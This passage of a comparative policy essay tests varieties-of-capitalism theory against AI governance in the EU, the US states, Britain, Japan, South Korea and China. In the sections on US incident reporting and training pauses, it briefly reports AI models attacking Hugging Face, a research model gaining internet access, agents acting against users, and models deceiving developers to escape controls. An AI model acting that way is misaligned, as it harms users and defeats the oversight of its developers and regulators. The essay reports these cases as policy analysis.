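Hall and Soskice's approach suggests that firms and workers in a coordinated economy will often defend the same institutions, because both have invested in skills and relationships that depend on them. German employers did this in the 1980s, according to Wood, when they protected the main union confederation. Employers and trade unionists disagreed, however, about the machinery exemption.

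In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), of the European Trade Union Confederation, blame lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the brake never engages. Without the Act's requirements, there might be no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They point out that the Act already had ways to avoid duplicate procedures and that the Machinery Regulation lacks equivalent rules on matters such as data quality and bias.

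The associations answer that machinery law already covers safety, including the safety of AI. They are partly right, because the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. But the rest of the Act's safeguards now depend on which AI requirements the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation, which it has until August 2028 to do. Until then, manufacturers can use the standards written for the Act, although Ståhl and Romani note that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one.

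Their description of a two-year limbo overstates the immediate loss. The high-risk rules for AI in products were not due to apply until August 2027, and the omnibus postponed them until August 2028 for other products. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will have its replacement rules at about the same time. The more serious worry is that the new rules will be weaker or late. According to Köver, the European consumer organisation BEUC feared that the Commission could later take more products out of the Act without new legislation.

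This disagreement is weak evidence against the theory. The confederation represents unions across Europe, including in countries that Hall and Soskice never called coordinated, and a German metalworkers' union might worry more about jobs at Siemens. The AI Act is also not an institution that German employers and workers built together. A works council deciding how to introduce the same forklift would be a fairer test.

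### Single-market law and the politics of rights

The Act can also be explained without reference to types of capitalism. The EU's power over products comes mainly from its power to create a single market, so it regulated AI with the method it already used for toys and machines: essential requirements in law, technical details in standards, and national inspections. This reading explains why Ireland and Germany apply the same rules. It also explains some of the Act's weaknesses. Crum cites Almada and Radu, who argue that a product safety law is a poor way to protect fundamental rights.

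The politics of rights explains other provisions. The same omnibus that relaxed rules for manufacturers banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Köver traces the ban to early 2026, when users of the chatbot Grok produced millions of such images within days. No one would have predicted the ban from how German or French firms coordinate.

Crum thinks the AI Act is best understood as "experimentalist governance", in which governments share broad aims but are unsure how to achieve them, so each tries its own methods, watches the results and borrows from the others. Crum finds this a better fit than Bradford's "Brussels effect", the idea that the EU's rules spread because global companies and other governments adopt them. The Act is mostly about procedures and leaves many standards open. It also runs two approaches side by side, with national authorities supervising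 high-risk uses and the AI Office supervising general-purpose models, and one may prove more useful than the other over time.

Crum's reading explains the code of practice and the AI Office's gradual enforcement well, but it explains the omnibus less well. An experimenting legislature would have revised the high-risk rules after seeing how they worked. The EU revised them before most had applied to anyone, mainly because of late standards and pressure from industry. The two approaches also exist largely because ChatGPT was released halfway through the negotiations, and Crum acknowledges that the combination may not have been deliberate.

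These explanations overlap with Hall and Soskice's theory in one respect. The EU sets aims in law and leaves the details to private standards bodies, an approach that resembles the German government's 1975 agreement with DIN. A coordinated economy may therefore have influenced the form of European product law long before AI. But that influence would apply to the whole EU, so it would give Germany no particular advantage over Ireland in governing AI.

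## How the United States governs frontier AI

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so the United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. State laws, lawsuits, voluntary federal testing and the companies' own safety rules govern frontier AI instead. If Hall and Soskice's view of policy applies to AI, these should mostly be market-incentive policies.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

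The oldest of these instruments is the safety framework, a document in which a developer states which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. A framework might require, for example, stronger filters and better protection against theft before the release of a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

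These frameworks began as promises, with little to enforce them except the company's reputation. Competition does little to enforce them because most victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, so a careful company wins little extra business. A purely voluntary framework is therefore not a market-incentive policy, nor any other kind of government policy. Three states have since made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

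### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes SB 53 as a step back from direct mandates towards disclosure. Legislators dropped mandatory audits from the bill and raised the revenue threshold for its main duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted changes.

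The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 1 trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) count towards the total.

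Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers only three sources of such harm: a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a model committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human supervision; and a model escaping human control.

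With each new model, these companies must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

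The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can seek it. The EU's maximum for a company with sales of 40 billion, in euros or dollars, is about a thousand times as large. SB 53 does not fine developers below the revenue threshold, so a start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and face no fine for failing to report an incident.

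New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law, and that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

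New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must register with the department and pay a share of its costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The office may add more to the state's capacity to govern AI than the shorter deadline does, because it can revise details without a new statute and developers' payments can fund expert staff.

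Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require an independent audit of large frontier developers every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also sets detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). But auditors will check each company against its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily. Tate makes a similar objection to quality management certificates.

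| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

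All three are mainly market-incentive policies, since they rely on disclosure rather than on cooperation between developers. But they make little use of liability. SB 53 does not make a developer responsible for harm that occurs once others use its model, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) points out. New York's law gives private individuals no right to sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

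### A break-out that a developer might not have to report

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

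The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 apparently did not physically hurt anyone, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the conditions on deception. The company would have been the first to judge whether it did. This is a serious weakness, because near misses let a government learn with the least harm.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US House of Representatives, has a better definition of an incident. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, lists loss of control as an incident without requiring that anyone be hurt.

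SB 53 is also stronger than the EU's AI Act in that it clearly covers the risks of models used inside a company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The EU Act may not cover these risks.

### Lawsuits over promises of safety

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits are separate but that the states share lawyers and much of the text. The states mainly claim that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

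The plaintiffs also mention agents that act against their users' wishes, and Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants policies that apply to the whole industry.

Lawsuits like this are the most familiar form of liability in the United States, and they can cost a company far more than the fines in the state AI laws. Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over harm to children, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But lawsuits are slow. The litigation against Meta began in 2023, and frontier developers can release several generations of models in three years. Some of the allegations against OpenAI may already be out of date, because it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

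Lawsuits can also discourage candour. The states cite OpenAI's own statements about the Hugging Face incident to support their claims about dangerous agents. Hall and Soskice thought firms withhold information because of this danger, and OpenAI's competitors now have an example of it. A legal duty to report reduces this problem, but only for incidents it clearly covers.

### Federal testing without federal powers

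The federal government tests frontier models through CAISI, a centre within NIST, mostly by agreement with the developers. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI has no power to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI's tests found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another known type of attack could have taken over the user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission, as it did in 2025 with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

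Testing agreements do not fit either of Hall and Soskice's categories well. They require a company to share private information, as coordination-oriented policies do, but no business association takes part and rivals need not cooperate. CAISI's inability to punish developers may even help, since they risk less by showing it a flaw. But a developer can also refuse testing or decide how much access to give.

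In June 2026 the president signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, according to a news summary from that month that cites the trade publication FedScoop. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill released two days later, would codify existing federal AI programmes. It would give CAISI a statutory basis, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

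The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary in the Department of Commerce to write rules, receive incident reports and license independent verifiers. CAISI is part of NIST, which belongs to the same department. If Commerce gains the power to punish developers, they may voluntarily share less information with CAISI, so Congress would need to make sure that mandatory reports make up for the lost information.

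### The attempt to override the states

For most of the past year the White House tried to stop states from regulating AI developers. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement saying that federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts these moves and notes that none of them is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law.

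Even so, federal pressure may have had some effect. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original and before any court had ruled.

The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock calls it the best federal proposal on frontier safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws so broadly.

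Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep more protective laws. For example, if Congress required incident reports within ten days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one. Deciding which law is more protective would be harder where one state requires audits and another gives its regulator broader powers.

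Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies cannot comply with 50 different state rules. This objection is weak against the three state frontier laws passed so far, because they are so similar. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the three laws already amount to a national framework. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The objection is stronger against laws on particular uses of AI, which differ more.

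Prediction 2 implies that the federal government will resist rules that burden frontier developers. Its campaign against state laws supports this, but rivalry with China explains the campaign at least as well. The campaign has also weakened since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock describes a remarkable shift among Trump administration officials, who had dismissed the security risks of AI for months. That shift took only a few weeks, so a theory based on slow-changing institutions cannot explain it.

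The states' actions also count against the prediction. California has the most to lose from rules on frontier developers, yet it passed the first of these laws, though its legislators shielded the industry somewhat by dropping audits. None of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October is home to a leading developer, and seven have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Politicians in both parties are willing to act against frontier developers, particularly where few voters work for one.

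### Who can stop a training run

In Hall and Soskice's account, nearly unilateral control helps American managers pursue radical innovation. It can also help with safety, because managers can make changes faster than a regulator could. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

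The contrast with Germany is smaller than it seems. An eleven-day pause in training need not cause layoffs or change working conditions, so a German developer could probably have ordered one without its works council's agreement. Consultation would matter more if a company had to close a line of research and dismiss its staff.

Managerial control is limited because the people who order a pause can also end it. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to get anyone's approval before it resumed. Competition also limits how long a voluntary pause can last. Eleven days is less than a tenth of the four-month lead that the best closed models had over open-weight ones in early 2026, but a three-month pause would have used up most of it. OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August, but that pause did not prevent another incident.

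Companies can also drop commitments that require more than a short pause. The states' suits cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes promises in a framework harder to abandon. But the company may change the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A strict framework therefore creates more legal risk than a vague one, so a company's lawyers have a reason to recommend vague wording.

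### Leaving and speaking out

American labour markets let worried employees act without their managers' agreement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could cause human extinction, and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to the risk afterwards. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

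Employees can resign in protest more easily when many other employers want their skills. Hall and Soskice thought this mobility favours radical innovation, and here it also lets the public learn things that companies might not volunteer.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions forbid retaliation against employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who sues needs to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The provisions do not cover warnings to the press, so an employee who wants to warn the public may still have to resign first.

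Departures can also weaken safety work inside a company. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about a problem may leave first, and those who stay complain less. Suppose 10 members of a 50-person safety team think a release is too dangerous. If all 10 resign, the public gets a clear warning, but none of them will be there to object to the next release. The company also loses what they knew about how its models fail.

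Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the benefits of leaving are greater, and urged safety-minded staff to go in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed but still said publicly that the risk of human extinction within a decade is above 10 per cent, though he judges current models to be low-risk. Someone in his position can influence how the company trains its next model, but only while the company keeps listening.

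Resignations are an irregular source of information about safety teams, since they work only when someone with inside knowledge is alarmed enough to leave. Two prominent resignations do not show that the teams are shrinking, and it would be safer to treat resignations as a reason to investigate than to rely on them for regular information.

### How fast American policy changed

Prediction 4 is that liberal economies change their rules faster. The state-level evidence from 2026 mostly supports it. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, New York amended the RAISE Act within about three months of adopting it, and Illinois then added audits. Within about six months, the White House went from threatening states with lawsuits to setting up reviews of frontier models.

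Congress has been much slower. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers in September were more willing to regulate but might take a while to do it. Democrats then won both houses in November. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but suggests the elections could lead to a federal standard.

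These differences reflect the American constitution more than the type of economy. Congress and the California legislature operate in the same liberal market economy but at very different speeds. The EU also passed its amendments to the AI Act in seven months, so fast lawmaking in 2026 was not limited to liberal economies. It was not always good for safety either, since Colorado weakened its law about as quickly as Illinois passed a new one.

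On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something that the theory says American firms find difficult. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and to revise the limits over time. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

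perplexity = 1 ÷ (the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token)

The typical probability is a geometric mean. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that gives it 1 in 2 has a perplexity of 2. A limit on ability would therefore be a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity is a precise and inexpensive measure, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised strong objections to it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That training can make a model better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could comply with the limit and still build a much more dangerous model. Kaplan nevertheless published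 Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate.

The proposal has not yet been adopted. An agreement among American rivals to hold back their products could break antitrust law unless the government approved it, and it would not bind Chinese developers. If the companies did reach an agreement, it would be good evidence against the view that firms in liberal economies cannot coordinate. It would also fit Culpepper's more hopeful view, since a few leading firms would have to act first.

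### Adaptive governance or the goodwill of firms

The American approach can reasonably be called adaptive. California and two other states have tried versions of the same law, and each later version added something California's lacked. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. Lawsuits, resignations and federal tests can reveal different problems, so no single agency has to notice everything. If Congress sets a national minimum, states can keep experimenting above it.

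The system arguably depends on the goodwill of the firms it governs. They write the standards that auditors will check them against, usually learn of incidents first, choose whether to give CAISI access, and decide when to pause. The European Commission can order a model off the market in extreme cases, but SB 53 gives no Californian official that power. A company could publish a weak framework, follow it exactly and release a dangerous model without violating the law.

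The first verdict is more accurate for disclosure, and the second for control. American governments have become quicker at finding out what developers are doing, although they still rely heavily on the companies' own accounts. They have made much less progress on stopping developers that will not stop voluntarily. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, will not change this unless lawmakers set minimum standards for what a framework must contain. The FRONTIER Act would require the new under secretary to start writing such standards within 180 days.

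## Whether countries of the same type govern AI alike

Comparing only the EU and the United States has the same weakness as Hall and Soskice's comparison of German and American patents. The EU and the United States differ in many ways, any of which could explain why only the EU has an AI Act. Taylor found that the patent pattern attributed to liberal economies depended heavily on the United States, so American AI policy may also be a poor guide to other liberal economies.

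Prediction 5 is that countries of the same type govern AI similarly. The best places to test it are outside the EU, because EU members are subject to the same AI Act whatever their type. For each country, the main questions are whether a national law binds frontier developers, whether a government body tests their models, and how officials get companies to comply.

### Britain's testing institute

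Britain has no general AI law. Lord (Stewart) Wood of Anfield explained for the government in a written answer of September 2026 that existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Wood had earlier argued, in Hall and Soskice's book, that a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law. Labour has had a large majority since 2024 and has not used it to regulate frontier developers, so the lack of a law reflects the government's choice more than a limit on its power.

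Britain has put its effort into the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI had roughly 100 employees in May and £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart, CAISI, would receive about $10 million for the year. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI.

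This expertise has given Britain access that most governments lack. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its testers also needed only about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

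AISI tells a company about the flaws it finds, and the company tries to fix them and reports back. Like CAISI's testing agreements, this arrangement depends on trust between the agency and each developer. That trust is limited, since companies do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their leading models.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks that Britain relies too heavily on this goodwill. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or action when the government and the developer disagree about the model's safety. The ten gaps it lists in British policy include mandatory incident reporting and adequate protection for whistleblowers, both of which California already has in some form. It also points out that most leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond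 British jurisdiction.

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage risks, and AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on it at their November 2027 summit, and indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill.

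If Hall and Soskice are right about international rules, the compact has a reasonable chance of attracting signatures, because its aims leave each country free to choose who writes the standards and who does the checking. But that freedom also makes it easier to sign without changing anything. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

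### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia both considered binding rules for AI but did not adopt them. The Canadian government proposed an AI and Data Act in 2022, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Australia consulted in 2024 on ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead.

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) lists five early efforts to regulate AI: the Canadian bill, the EU's AI Act, a Brazilian bill, China's rules on generative AI, and President Biden's executive order of 2023. Only the Canadian and American measures came from liberal economies, and neither lasted beyond January 2025. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the Canadian bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. This slightly favours the view that coordinated economies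 keep steadier rules, though neither event had much to do with how firms coordinate.

Canada and Australia also created AI safety institutes, both much smaller than Britain's. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and Australia promised about A$30 million. Canada's commitment, roughly £27 million, is about 65 pence per Canadian, while AISI's £360 million is more than £5 per Briton. The two sums may cover different periods, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. So although none of the three countries has a binding national law on frontier developers, their governments differ in how much they can find out about the models.

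### Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 fits the idea of a coordinated economy well. It calls for companies to cooperate with official AI policy and limits the government's powers to investigation, guidance and advice, as the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun explains in *AI法見直し* (2026).

The government soon found this too weak. It adopted a national AI plan under the law in December 2025 and was revising it by June, partly because models such as Mythos had increased the risk of cyberattacks, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. On 18 November a government working group outlined binding duties for providers of high-performance AI that could help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism. They would have to take safety measures and report to the state. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案*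 (2026) adds that the duties would cover foreign companies and that penalties would apply only to those that defy reporting duties or orders. Nine days later, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill to strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties.

Prediction 4 was that coordinated economies would keep their rules more stable. But Japan, a coordinated economy, was drafting penalties only 18 months after it passed a law without any, a reversal about as quick as the White House's.

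South Korea is harder to classify. Hall and Soskice did not put it in either main group, but they mentioned it with Japan as a country where coordination runs through families of companies. Taylor left it out of his test. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and, like California's SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that operators of models above this threshold may have to manage risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a dangerous service.

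So far the Korean law has been mild in practice. Compute is only one of the criteria for the frontier duties. When the law took effect, the government believed that no model anywhere met every criterion, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, roughly a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. The ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year.

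South Korea does use a business association to run its policy. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry operates its help desk for the act through the Korea Software Industry Association. Hall and Soskice expected this sort of arrangement in a coordinated economy, but the help desk mainly tells companies what the law requires, so it is only weak evidence that the government learns much from the association.

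Lawyers and officials disagree about what the Korean law needs next. At an event in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won complained that it is unclear who has which duties, and that victims lack good procedures for getting compensation when an AI acts on its own and causes an accident (Kim 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*). Ten days earlier, the national AI strategy committee had decided to clarify companies' existing duties before adding more. It also set up a superintelligence task force to identify ten improvements to the national AI plan by June 2027. There is also pressure to legislate. According to Kim's report on the committee's meeting, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026), members of the current parliament had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years.

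The resemblance between Japan's draft and South Korea's act is the best evidence for prediction 5. Both start with guidance, move on to an order, and keep penalties mainly for companies that disobey. But the two neighbours could have written similar laws for other reasons. Korean public law borrowed heavily from Japan's, and officials in both countries have long steered companies through informal guidance.

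### Switzerland and Norway

Switzerland and Norway are both small, rich and outside the EU, and Meelen and colleagues classed both as stable coordinated economies. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided against a general AI law. It chose to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and to amend existing laws, mostly sector by sector. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Swiss government ordered a draft for consultation by the end of 2026. Norway's government proposed a law in 2025 that would bring the EU's entire AI Act into Norwegian law and have the national communications authority coordinate enforcement.

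Membership in the European Economic Area explains this difference better than the type of economy does. Its members adopt most of the EU's single-market law. Norway is a member, but Swiss voters rejected membership in 1992. If they had approved it, Switzerland would probably be adopting the AI Act too, even with the same banks, apprenticeships and employers' associations.

### China

China regulated generative AI earlier than any country in Hall and Soskice's table. *From Models of Capitalism to Models of Regulation* (Tonev, 2024) applies the varieties of capitalism framework to this difference. It adopts other researchers' classification of China as a "state-permeated" economy, in which the state has both economic and political control, and links this to China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media such as deepfakes, and generative AI services (2023). The United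 States, a liberal market economy, relied more on markets, ethical principles and voluntary commitments.

The connection is plausible, but Tonev compares only two countries, and China is the only one of its type, so the comparison can't show whether countries of that type govern AI alike. Testing the connection would require including other state-led economies, such as Vietnam or Saudi Arabia.

China's rules also differ in purpose from those in California or South Korea. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules on synthetic media require providers to keep to the "correct political direction". A model that never criticises the government could satisfy these rules even if it helped users hack a power station. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) notes that China's centralised directives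 can take effect quickly on a large scale, but limit public transparency and outside oversight. Chinese officials may be better informed than Californian ones because they can see every registered algorithm, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

### The countries side by side

The table shows the position in early December 2026. It lists South Korea as coordinated because of Hall and Soskice's comparison with Japan.

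| Type | Country | General AI law | State testing body | Binding national duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Britain | None | AISI, about 100 staff, £360 million plus £120 million | None |
| Liberal | Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | AI Safety Institute, C$50 million over five years | None |
| Liberal | Australia | None | AI Safety Institute, about A$30 million | None |
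| Coordinated | Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025), without penalties | AI Safety Institute | None yet, but a bill is in preparation |
| Coordinated | South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI Safety Institute | Risk management and reporting |
| Coordinated | Switzerland | None | No dedicated institute | None |
| Coordinated | Norway | Taking over the EU's AI Act | No dedicated institute | Those of the EU act once it applies |
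| State-led | China | Several binding regulations | A network of institutes | Security assessment and registration for public services |

The three liberal countries look fairly similar, while the four coordinated ones differ widely. But the similarity among the liberal countries could be due to chance. If each country were equally likely to have a binding frontier law or not, all three would match one time in four. The United States also fits the pattern only at the federal level, because California has a binding law and New York and Illinois will soon have their own.

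Counting the EU's members separately could misleadingly suggest strong support for the theory. Among the sixteen countries that Hall and Soskice placed in their two main groups, seven of the ten coordinated economies have a law with binding duties on frontier developers, while only one of the six liberal economies, Ireland, does. All eight have the same law because they belong to the EU, so the seven coordinated members are closer to one observation than to seven. Outside the EU, no liberal economy has such a national law, and the only coordinated economy adopting one is Norway, which is taking it from the EU. Once we know whether a country belongs to the European single market, its type of economy adds nothing to the prediction.

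Broader comparisons also find mixed results. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* grouped 56 national AI strategies by theme. Australia, Britain and Ireland fell into the same cluster as the United States, which gives prediction 5 some support, but that cluster also included Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Moldova. Canada and New Zealand, both liberal, joined Germany and France in another cluster. Strategies also only state intentions, so governments with very similar strategies can enforce very different rules.

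### When Europe and America changed places

Another test is to follow the same places over time. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel compared American and European rules on health, safety and environmental risks since 1960. American rules were generally stricter until about 1990. For example, the United States forced car makers to cut exhaust emissions sharply in the 1970s, years before Europe did. After 1990 the EU regulated many new risks more strictly, including hormone-treated beef, genetically modified crops and hazardous chemicals.

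The United States remained a liberal economy and Germany a coordinated one, so this fairly stable difference cannot explain why the stricter side changed around 1990. Vogel attributes the change to public alarm about particular risks, the preferences of influential politicians, and the way officials judge evidence. American politicians became polarised over regulation, and American officials increasingly wanted scientific proof of harm before acting. The EU, by contrast, adopted the precautionary principle, which permits action under uncertainty.

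Critics object that Vogel chose prominent cases rather than a random sample. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) had already tested the supposed reversal more systematically in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They listed almost 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random, and judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average over the whole period. They did find a modest shift towards stricter European rules after about 1990, but for most kinds of comparison they saw a mixture of trends, of which the most common was no change.

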